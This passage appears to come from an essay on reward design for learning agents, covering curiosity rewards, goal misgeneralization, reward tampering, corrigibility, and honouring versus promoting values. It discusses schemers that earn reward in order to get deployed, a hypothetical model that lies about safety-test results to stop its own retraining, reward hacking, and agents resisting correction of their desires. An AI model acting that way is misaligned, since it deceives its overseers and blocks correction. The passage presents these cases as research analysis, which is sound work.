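The last of these comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who began work on artificial curiosity around 1990. The agent can use any regularity in its experience to store that experience in less space, so the number of bits a better program saves measures how much regularity the agent has just discovered.

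### Three screens

These rewards can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose an agent can watch any of three screens, each showing one light or dark square per second. One screen is blank, so its squares are always dark. Another shows static, so each square is light or dark at random. The third repeats a pattern of eight squares. The agent knows all of this but not what the pattern is.

Surprise is a convenient measure of prediction error here. The agent's surprise at a square is −log₂ of the probability it had given to what it saw, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 bits for something it was certain of. The table shows each agent's reward per second, including one rewarded for *avoiding* surprise.

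| Reward | Blank | Static | Pattern, first 8 seconds | Pattern, after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain about the screen's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding surprise | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose an agent can watch a screen of static, a screen showing a pattern it can learn, or a blank screen. An agent rewarded for surprise is at first indifferent between the static and the pattern. After eight seconds it has learned the pattern, so it switches to the static and stays there. An agent rewarded for information gain watches the pattern until it has learned it, and then has no reason to prefer any of the three screens. A designer would want this, because the agent is then free to look for something else to learn. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise picks the blank screen from the start.

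Information gain depends on what the information is about, though. An agent watching static learns nothing new about the rule that produces it, but still learns the current state of the screen from each square. In Belikov's example of a fair die, if the hidden fact is which face is up, every throw provides about 2.6 bits, and the agent can keep gaining information by throwing the die forever.

Learning progress should work like information gain about the rule, and Belikov lists it among the rewards that don't leave an agent trapped by noise. That is true of the exact definition but not of the approximation above, which tests the new model on the same observation it has just learned from. Suppose the agent estimates the chance of a light square in the static at 0.5 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each square it sees, counting light as 1 and dark as 0. When a light square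 appears, the estimate rises to 0.55 and the error on that square falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the next square is dark, the estimate falls to 0.495 and the error on that square falls from 0.55 to 0.495. The agent seems to make progress every second, but its predictions of future squares never improve. The designer can avoid this by testing the old and new models on squares that the agent hasn't just trained on.

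Compression progress avoids it too, because it scores both programs on the whole history. It also rewards the agent at a different time, when the agent notices a pattern rather than while it is watching beforehand. Suppose nobody has told the agent that the third screen repeats, so it stores each square as one bit. After two showings of the pattern it has used 16 bits. If it then notices the repetition, it can store the eight squares once, plus a short note that they repeat. This saves nearly 8 bits, and the agent is rewarded for the saving.

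An agent that notices the repetition only after ten showings saves about 72 bits instead of 8, because it has more history to compress. If the agent can choose when to look for patterns, it may therefore do better by waiting.

All the learning rewards stop once the pattern is familiar, so they pay for acquiring knowledge but not for having it. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, also object that such rewards tie an agent's knowledge to whatever environment it happens to be in. They would instead reward an agent for the state of its knowledge. Their measure, *representational empowerment*, is

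max I(*Z*′; ω | *Z*),

where *Z* is the agent's present library of concepts and skills, ω is a sequence of changes it could make to the library, and *Z*′ is the result. I is mutual information, which is high here if the agent could turn its library into many different ones and could predict which change would produce which. In the video game Minecraft, an agent that wants control over its surroundings might build a wooden fortress that suits the local forest. An agent with this reward would care more about learning building techniques, which it could also use in a desert.

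This rewards a capacity about as directly as anyone has proposed. But a library could be flexible and easy to control without containing anything true or useful. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider a new skill for the library only after it has proved useful in some task, so the reward still depends on results to determine what counts as knowledge.

### The television and the dark room

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested something like the static screen by giving a curious agent a television whose channel it could change. According to Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal eventually. The agent that stopped to watch animated flowers in Pokémon Red had a similar problem with a reward for novelty.

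Belikov describes a common remedy, in which the designer trains a second model to predict the agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it. To do this well, the model needs only information about things the agent controls. The agent then earns reward only for unexpected changes in the information this model uses. This should work for static that plays regardless of what the agent does. It may not work for a television with a remote control, because the agent's own action causes the unpredictable change.

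An agent rewarded for control, meaning for having many options with predictable effects, might likewise spend all its time flicking a switch with many settings. Belikov thinks no adjustment to the agent is likely to solve this, and suggests changing the environment instead. People who enjoy video games eventually have to stop and eat. If a simulated agent's actions used up energy, and low energy made its movements weak and erratic, it too would have to leave the switch. Belikov proposes experiments to test this.

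The blank screen has a counterpart in neuroscience, known as the *dark-room problem*. According to an influential theory by Karl Friston, the brain works to minimize surprise over the long run. Critics reply that the surest way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which animals don't do.

Friston and others have answered that surprise depends on what an animal expects. One that expects to be fed and active would be very surprised to find itself starving in the dark. This answers the objection, but it uses the animal's expectations in place of a reward function. Those expectations still need explaining, and the explanation is presumably that evolution favoured animals that had them.

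### A search for drives

If every handwritten reward for curiosity has a weakness, an automatic search might find a better one. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, made such searches more practical. They used a neural network as the reward function and gradually adjusted it so that agents trained on it earned more reward from the task over their lifetimes, rather than testing candidates one by one. The network learned to reward agents for exploring places they were uncertain about. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of learning agents and in environments that responded differently to actions, while policies copied between agents did not transfer well. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what an agent should aim for, which can stay the same when the way to achieve it changes.

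Metoyer also asked whether rewards found by search help on a task that wasn't used in the search, and whether they resist a loophole that didn't exist during it. Metoyer published the plan, including every statistical test, before running the search, so the main results can't come from picking favourable comparisons afterwards.

The agents lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated rooms with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gave them four needs, which they could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. A need *h*ₖ runs from 0 to 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. It may also grow over time. The total drive is

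*V*(*h*) = Σ *w*ₖ · *h*ₖ²,

where *w*ₖ is the weight of need *k*. At each step the agent earned whatever the task paid plus the fall in *V*, much as an animal might feel relief on eating.

Metoyer tried 120 candidate rewards chosen at random and another 120 chosen by CMA-ES, a method that concentrates its later guesses around its earlier successes. Both searches used the same two training tasks. The best reward from CMA-ES comes to about 0.16 for the first pickup of an episode, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box. It gives no reward for repeating any of these, although the need for new views returns.

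The table shows the average success rate over all of training, for 20 runs of each kind. KeyCorridor is the task the search never used. The last row shows results for a reward that Metoyer designed by hand for an earlier paper.

| Reward added to the task's own | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
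| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

A reward found on two tasks helped a great deal on a third, where agents without it learned almost nothing. Even with the reward, only 4 of the 20 runs ended up solving the third task reliably.

The handmade reward solved KeyCorridor in all 20, but it had an advantage there because Metoyer had set it to count only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. On UnlockPickup, where it used general events like those in the search, it did much worse than either searched reward. This suggests that knowing which events matter helps more than a good general drive, but doesn't prove it, because the handmade reward also let its needs grow back. Metoyer suggests that this may matter on KeyCorridor, where the agent has several doors to open. The searched reward counts the first door, which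 may be the wrong one, and then gives little reason to open another. The records don't show which doors the agents opened, so this is still a guess.

Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey, changing only one action, which normally does nothing. It now set all four needs to zero, and the agent received the whole fall in *V* as reward. (In the terms used earlier for reward tampering, the agent feeds false information to its reward function.) With this reset, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. The agents also did worse than those with no added reward, which had scored 0.286, although Metoyer hadn't planned a formal test of that comparison.

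The agents gained very little in exchange. The reward design caps the total reward from the four needs at about 0.64 per episode. Agents with the reset collected 0.637 on average, while agents without it collected 0.592 just by doing the task. An agent could have pressed the button once, collected nearly all of the 0.64, and then solved the task for additional reward. Solving the task was therefore still part of the best policy, but the agents failed to learn that policy.

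The agents with the reset button don't seem to have become addicted to it either. In the last tenth of training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random. Their behaviour stayed fairly random overall, while agents without the reset settled into a definite routine. This is probably because one press removes the needs to pick up, drop and open things for the rest of the episode. Picking up the key then earns no reward, so the agent loses the guidance that made the reward useful.

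This was one reward on one small task, with a loophole the agent could use without penalty. But it is hard to dispute Metoyer's general lesson that a search can weed out only the failures that occur in its environments. Designers should therefore include the loopholes they can think of, though they will still miss others.

### The feeling of having understood

Evolution's search had the same limitation, and people seem to have a reward for understanding that they can obtain without understanding anything.

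The psychologist Alison Gopnik described this reward in her 1998 paper *Explanation as Orgasm*. She argues that finding an explanation has a distinctive feeling, which is to forming theories what orgasm is to having children. It can seem to us that we form theories to enjoy the explanation, but on this account we evolved to enjoy explanations because that keeps us forming theories. This makes sense of children's constant questions and experiments, since knowing what causes what helps with nearly everything else they will do.

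Evolution can favor enjoying explanations even though a satisfying explanation can be false, just as it can favor enjoying sex even though sex usually doesn't lead to children. It is enough that people who enjoy explanations end up, on the whole, with better theories than people who don't.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), considers what happens when someone deliberately produces a feeling of clarity in others. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so we need some signal that we have thought about a question for long enough. Nguyen suggests that a sense of clarity is often that signal, so anyone who can create it can get us to stop thinking early. Conspiracy theories do this by offering one explanation for every event. Nguyen's other main example is the simple scores that large institutions use, which make hard questions of value look settled.

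Something similar can happen without bad intentions, as with the Turkish pupils who wrongly thought the AI tutor had improved their exam results. Nguyen recommends being suspicious of a sudden, effortless sense of clarity, just as people have learned to be wary of food that tastes too good.

An artificial learner could have an advantage over us in judging theories, if its designer chooses the reward carefully. A conspiracy theory feels like a great discovery to us because it can account for anything that happens. By Schmidhuber's measure, an agent would get no reward for finding such a theory. The theory would have fitted any other course of events equally well, so it doesn't help to predict the real one and saves no bits when the agent stores its history.

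## Which of the two will the trained agent come to want?

An agent rewarded for compressing its history might come to care about compression, but it might instead come to like puzzles, one particular screen, or anything else that usually came just before the reward. Likewise, a language model rewarded for right answers might come to care about something other than right answers.

Suppose a model learns to solve equations on problems where only algebra works, and the answer key has no mistakes. Using algebra, getting the right answer and receiving reward then always occur together. The trained model might value any of the three, and the designer could never tell which from more training on the same kind of problem. To find out, the designer needs situations where the three don't all occur together.

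| Situation | Model that values algebra | Model that values right answers | Model that values reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source offers the answer for less work | Does the algebra anyway | Copies the answer | Copies the answer |
| The model notices a wrong answer in the key | Does the algebra and reports the result | Gives the right answer | Gives the key's answer |

Neither test separates all three models, but the two together do.

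### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments of this kind, on agents that learn to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

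An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the success rate can be misleading. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner after the cheese had moved. A third agent learned to reach a yellow line, and its training left open whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

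The game of keys and chests is the most relevant to capacities. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. The reward was for an outcome, but the agent came to want a means to it. A model rewarded for right answers might likewise come to value algebra, even where it doesn't help.

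An agent need not have one consistent want. The CoinRun agent was trained with two networks, an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there. So the critic had learned to value the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and the coin had little influence on either.

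Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new situation, but pursuing some goal explains its behaviour better than following a fixed routine does. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for an agent that had memorized one path and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

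### Making the exceptions count

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to go for the coin if it could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. But the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large part of the maze.

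*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why training can fail to correct an agent that ignores rare exceptions. Suppose the most an agent can earn on any level is 1, and training brings its average to within 0.05 of the best possible. If the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in the corner, always heading for the corner loses it at most 1 on each level where the cheese is elsewhere. If those levels make up 5% of training or less, its average is still within 0.05 of the best, so it can finish training with the wrong goal.

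Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent gets on a level and the most any policy could get there. An adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose levels where doing so loses a lot of reward. The researchers prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret to within 0.05 of the minimum, its average reward will be within 0.05 of the best possible on *any* mixture of the available levels.

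In the quadratic example, trying whole numbers is right 85 percentage points less often than deriving when the equation has awkward roots. On other equations, deriving is right 5 percentage points less often than trying whole numbers. If the model must use one method throughout, deriving has a much lower worst-case regret, however rare the awkward equations are. Deriving has the higher average accuracy only if awkward equations are common enough.

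But regret still measures results. A model that could tell the two kinds of equation apart would do best by trying whole numbers on the easy ones and using algebra on the others. So this training should make an agent pursue right answers more reliably, but it gives the agent no reason to value the algebra.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached around 10% in two of the three games and around 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each, worked in all three games at every share tested.

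Designers usually don't know the best possible score. When the same method estimated it from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of keys and chests. High scores were hard to find by chance in the levels with few chests, so the method probably underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best score. The approach also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and an adversary that can find or create those levels.

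### Does reward make an agent want reward?

The agents in these games came to want things in the world, such as keys or a corner. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a very capable agent is unlikely to want the reward itself, though many people have expected it to.

Turner's example is eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or the decision to raise the slice to your mouth. If you weren't thinking about reward, the reward can't strengthen any thought about reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will likewise get better at noticing rubbish and picking it up.

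Suppose the robot later works out that a button triggers its reward. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. A robot that wants the rubbish in the bin therefore has a reason not to press the button. Turner would call the robot a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chose reward over a finished task when it could have only one.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for descendants but produced animals that want other things.

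Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that their conditions don't hold for agents in the real world, which can't try everything. If those conditions held for people, you would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, even if you had never wanted to try it.

Turner acknowledges limits to the argument. It concerns training methods that adjust the policy directly, without a learned model of the environment, and Turner hadn't worked out how starting from a pretrained language model would affect it. Varied training might also encourage an interest in reward, because asking "What earns reward here?" helps with both mazes and sonnets, while a love of sonnets helps only with sonnets. Turner expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive.

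The essay's larger concession is Turner's view, given in a footnote, that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. Turner doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing, but the example makes it harder to use people as evidence that learners don't end up wanting reward.

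### What else decides

If training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, something else must decide between the candidates. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of agent that could all do as well as possible in training:

- A *reward-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected to it.
- A *schemer* wants something in the long term, such as power, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
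- A *kludge* has a collection of narrower wants, such as passing tests and pleasing a grader, which together earn the most reward.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that all of them have reason to behave the same way during training. After training, they could behave very differently.

An agent with the motives its designer intended may earn less reward than one that wants reward itself. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model can predict which ones, a model that wants to be right can earn at most 0.98 per problem on average, while a model that wants reward can earn 1. Training could still produce the model that wants to be right, because it rarely pushes an agent all the way to the best possible score. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have increased their reward.

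What the agent comes to want also depends on the model's earlier training on text, how simple the want is, and how much reasoning it requires. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and the agent needn't work out how reward would serve some further purpose. The same is true of some similar goals, such as keeping influence after training. Varied training favours general wants like these, because narrow habits won't cover every new task.

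Developers add a second round of selection by building on the models that score well and changing their methods when scores are low, so they are pursuing high reward even if no model is. They can also look for reward-seekers by offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful and actually giving it the reward. A reward-seeker would accept, but a model that wanted to keep its influence would refuse because it would expect the developers to train the harmful behaviour away. Refusing is therefore only weak evidence of good motives, and a model that recognized the two tests for algebra could mislead its designer in the same way.

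### Two demands on reward

A *goal* can mean either a *target state*, which the agent acts to bring about, like eating an ice cream, or a *success metric*, the quantity by which the agent judges how valuable such states are. Turner may be right that reward isn't usually a target state, but an agent that never stops learning still seems to need a success metric. It has to weigh what it wants now against the chance of discovering something better, so it needs a common scale for both.

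Paul de Font-Reaulx asks in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) what could play the role of reward in people. Whatever plays that role must provide a training signal simple enough to be innate and must also be worth aiming at.

If reward is the signal we get from things like food, sex and injury, it is simple enough to be innate but not worth aiming at. Science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways of getting the signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals we have acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture, it is worth aiming at but too sophisticated to be innate. It also doesn't explain how we learned those goals, since learning them would already have required something to aim at.

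De Font-Reaulx argues that the innate signal is evidence about a hidden quantity called *basic value*, and that the mind aims at basic value rather than at the signal. Similarly, the light reaching your eyes is evidence of how far away an object is, but you see the distance of the object, not of the light. Pressing a reward button would be like creating an optical illusion, and you can disregard the signal once you know where it came from. Reflection can also directly change what we value, as when you want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

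This explains why an agent could learn from reward without wanting to produce it artificially. But an agent built this way would still face the original ambiguity. If reward arrived only when algebra and right answers occurred together, it would be equally good evidence that either was valuable. The advantage is that the agent could represent its uncertainty and look for a case that would resolve it. It would also need a signal that wasn't systematically misleading. In De Font-Reaulx's example, an agent for which healthy eating has basic value wouldn't learn to eat healthily because its signal responds to sugar.

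### What grew with the reward

A researcher can also look inside a language model to see what its reward strengthens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems. The researchers saved 13 versions of the model over 600 training steps. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of *features*, many of which respond to something people can recognize. They trained one autoencoder on all the versions so that each feature had the same meaning in every version.

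The features that grew the most responded to arithmetic operators, symbols that mark off formulas, and boundaries between paragraphs or steps. Those that shrank responded to the things and units in the problem and to connecting text. Over training, the correlation with reward was 0.93 for one paragraph-break feature, and 0.92 and 0.84 for two step-boundary features.

This is partly because the reward required both the right number and an answer tag or box around it. The researchers tested whether the features mattered by taking the ones that had grown and adding them to the original model's activations, without any reinforcement learning.

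| Model | Right and properly marked | Right, however marked | Properly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled the model's accuracy on the rewarded measure but hardly changed how often the model reached the right answer. Adding the features had much the same effect, so most of the apparent improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

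Longer training improved the model's mathematics more. After another 2,000 steps, it got 40.8% of answers right, counting correct answers regardless of how the model marked them, compared with 30.0% for the original model in that comparison. The researchers also found a set of features that the arithmetic depended on. Switching these off in the trained model reduced its accuracy on school word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point.

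So the model needed a capacity for arithmetic to earn its reward, but at first the reward mostly strengthened something else that accompanied success. That fits Turner's account, but it doesn't show that the model *wanted* tidy formatting, because a feature shows what a network represents, not what it pursues. In another run, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving little but a tagged answer, and still earned high reward. It wrote solutions of normal length on new problems, so if it had learned to want short answers, it wanted them only on the problems it had trained on.

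### When to stop

Longer training brought some real improvement in arithmetic, but it can also make an agent's wants worse. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes this problem for a future AI that learns as the brain does. One learning process improves its knowledge of the world, as when you hear that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Another adjusts its desires to match its reward, as when you try a new activity and enjoy it.

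The longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires fit the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent may come to want approval it has extracted by threats. The designer could prevent this by stopping the process early, but then the agent keeps whatever desires it has at that point.

People sometimes prevent rewards from changing their desires. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who avoids a highly addictive drug. They foresee that taking it would be rewarding and would make them want more, and they don't want to become addicted, so they never take it and their desires don't change. Someone who is already addicted to alcohol may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their reward function to agree with their desires.

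We approve because we take the person's side. But the designer of the reward function would see an agent preventing its reward from changing its desires, which helps if those desires are good and is a problem if they need correcting. Byrnes expects capable agents to resist such changes by default, much as someone leading a long disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is.

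Stopping early also makes the result depend on the order in which the agent learns things. When the model that solved quadratics was trained on right answers, it used algebra more often at first and less often later. A designer who stopped training at the right moment would have kept the algebra. But the better desire doesn't always come first. Byrnes thinks an agent would learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it.

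A designer could instead pause only some of the changes. Byrnes theorizes that the brain does this, updating its sense of other people's feelings mainly when those people are present, so that we don't unlearn our concern for absent friends.

Byrnes sees a greater danger in fixing a desire whose meaning is vague. A person who asks whether a strange new way of life counts as "human flourishing" can consult their own reactions to it. An agent without human instincts would have only its learned associations, and these might conflict. Byrnes doesn't accept a language model's sensible answers about science fiction as a counterexample, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

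A desire for understanding would have the same problem. Suppose an agent learned to value understanding from proofs it could both check and explain. If it then found a proof it could check but not explain, its training wouldn't have settled whether it had the understanding it wanted.

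## Should an agent aim to act well, or to bring about more good action?

Suppose a designer trains an agent that values honesty and knows exactly what honesty is. The agent might care about being honest in what it says now, or it might want as much honesty as possible over time.

Acting well can conflict with bringing about more good action, for example when a lie would protect honesty later. Suppose a company plans to retrain its model to write advertisements, which will make the model much less truthful. The plan depends on a safety test, and the model can get the plan cancelled by lying about the results. A model that aims to be honest now will report the results accurately, while one that aims for the most honesty in total will lie, because one lie today prevents thousands of later ones.

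A designer who rewards the total amount of good action is again rewarding an outcome rather than the exercise of a capacity. If the designer rewards the total amount of honesty, for example, the agent will sometimes do best by telling a lie that leads to more honesty overall.

### Two kinds of pacifist

Philosophers distinguish *honouring* a value, which means acting in accordance with it yourself, from *promoting* it, which means bringing about as much of it as you can. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, gives the example of two pacifists. One refuses to use violence even if refusing leads to more violence overall. The other wants as little violence as possible, and would fight a war to end all wars. The two often agree in practice. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, for example, but they disagreed about the Second.

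Pettit defines consequentialism as the view that the right choice is always the one that best promotes what is valuable. Its opponents think we should honour at least some values rather than promote them. A person can honour a value over a whole life or at each moment, and the difference matters for the model that might lie to the company.

| What the agent values | A lie now would prevent five lies by others | A lie now would prevent five later lies of its own |
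|---|---|---|
| Honesty in the world | Lies | Lies |
| Its own honesty over its lifetime | Tells the truth | Lies |
| The honesty of what it is saying now | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |

Making the model care about its own honesty isn't enough, since the lies in the advertisements would also be the model's own.

Philosophers disagree about the last column. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* defends a duty to violate a few rights now if that is the only way to stop yourself from violating more later, arguing that our choices over time should be consistent. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) rejects this duty and ties the prohibition on violating rights to the time of acting as well as to the person. Steuwer's *Constraints You and Your Victims* also rejects the duty, appealing to the relation between the person acting and the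 would-be victim.

Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) argue in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified* that refusing to lie can be rational even when one lie would prevent five others. To the objection that if lying is so bad, we should want less of it, they reply that this assumes every reason for acting is a reason to bring something about. We have reason to bring about good states of the world because it makes sense to want them, and wanting them motivates us to produce them. But other motives, such as a feeling of obligation, are directed at doing or not doing something. If it makes sense to have those motives, we have reason to act on them too.

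Pettit sees a problem with honouring values. If I judge that honesty is right for everyone, I seem to have a reason to want everyone to be honest, and sometimes I could best satisfy that wish by lying. To avoid this conclusion, Pettit argues, people who honour values must treat "right" like "prudent". I can agree that an investment is prudent for you without having any reason of my own to want you to make it.

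This drawback seems acceptable to a designer, who doesn't have to share the agent's attitude. Pettit points out that even a consequentialist can recommend that people follow fixed habits instead of calculating what each choice will promote. A designer who wants as much honesty in the world as possible could therefore build an agent that just tells the truth, especially if the agent might be wrong about which lies would lead to more honesty.

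An agent that aimed to bring about more honesty might not be honest itself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Pettit's later book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, we value honest people for being disposed to tell us the truth even if circumstances changed, including in many circumstances where the truth does no good. A model that would lie whenever lying secured enough honesty later lacks that disposition, even if it never has occasion to lie.

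### Staying in control

Steven Byrnes makes a related distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* between desires about the state of the world after a course of action is over and desires that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way.

Byrnes wants to explain how an AI could be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people switch it off or change its goals. A corrigible AI would repair a broken off switch and wouldn't try to influence whether anyone pressed it. Suppose a designer gives an AI the goal that humans end up in control. The AI could take power now and still meet that goal by handing it back much later. It couldn't do this if the goal were for humans to *remain* in control.

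Byrnes sketches an AI that gives each possible plan two scores, one for how well it would achieve some task and one for how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. The AI picks a plan that scores well on both. It wouldn't plan to make itself less corrigible, because such a plan would get a poor second score. Byrnes expects any powerful AI to have some desires about the distant future, so the proposal adds another kind of desire without removing those.

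One commenter on the essay asked why "humans remain in control" isn't just a desire about the future, namely that humans be in control at every moment from now on. It could be, but an AI that added up those moments might take control for an hour today to secure human control over the next century. To rule this out, the desire has to give human control now more weight than any amount of human control later.

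The same commenter asked how the AI should combine the two scores. If control counts for enough to keep the AI safe, the AI may be useless. If it counts for less, the AI may choose a series of plans that each reduce human control slightly and together end it.

Another commenter argued that control depends on what would happen if people tried to use the switch. Suppose an AI would rather turn off than stay on if somebody presses the switch, but most prefers that nobody presses it. It then has a reason to stop people from wanting to press it. Byrnes replied that the essay was a rebuttal to the claim that this approach can't work, not a finished plan.

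People seem to have desires of both kinds. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes contrasts wanting to impress a friend tomorrow with feeling proud of what you are doing now. Wanting to impress the friend leads to planning and sometimes to deception. Pride doesn't lead directly to either, because it depends on what you are doing and thinking at the time.

### Can't we call anything maximizing?

The distinction between honouring and promoting faces a technical objection, which Byrnes introduces with the example of a restaurant customer. The customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This looks like a foolish way to lose money, unless the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and finds that worth the small price.

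The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour is the best possible according to some ranking of complete histories of the world. For example, we could rank the history in which the agent does what it actually does above all the others. So an agent that honours honesty is also maximizing something, and the distinction seems to disappear.

Moral philosophers have a similar technique called *consequentializing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that an act's outcome can include everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including the act itself. Philosophers can then restate a theory that forbids breaking promises as one that ranks outcomes with broken promises lower. But if Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own, this ranking favors breaking it, since two broken promises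 are worse than one. Consequentializers therefore usually let the ranking depend on who is acting. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise ranks highest for him because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) considers the worry that this makes consequentialism empty. If "the good" can be defined to fit any theory's verdicts, then "maximize the good" means little more than "do what is right". Brown replies that consequentialism still rules some theories out. For instance, it can't accommodate a theory on which sometimes every available act is wrong, because at least one of those acts will have an outcome no worse than any other's. On Brown's definition, consequentialism also requires the same ranking for everyone, which excludes the special ranking for Abe.

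Whether a theory counts as maximizing matters little to a designer. If one model lies to the company and another doesn't, describing both as maximizers only means saying that they maximize different things. To describe a model that is honest at each moment, the ranking has to refer to the model's own present act and give it priority over later ones.

Peli Grietzer suggests telling the two kinds of ranking apart by taking a complete history of the world, changing only whether the agent performs the act, and seeing how much the history's value changes. Suppose a history contains a million honest statements by the model and one lie. If the model values the total amount of honesty, replacing the lie with the truth adds about one part in a million to the history's value. If the model instead cares about being honest now, as it decides whether to tell that lie, the replacement changes nearly everything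 that matters to its decision.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer's test comes from *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The essay argues that rational people don't act for the sake of final goals, and that AI systems shouldn't either. People instead take part in *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship, art and sport. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, in which good actions reliably tend to cause more good actions. The idea draws heavily on Aristotle and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

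Grietzer's formula for acting well in a practice is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". An artist promotes art artistically, and someone who cares about kindness promotes kindness kindly. The formula combines honouring *x* with promoting it. A mathematician wants there to be more good mathematics and tries to achieve this by doing good mathematics.

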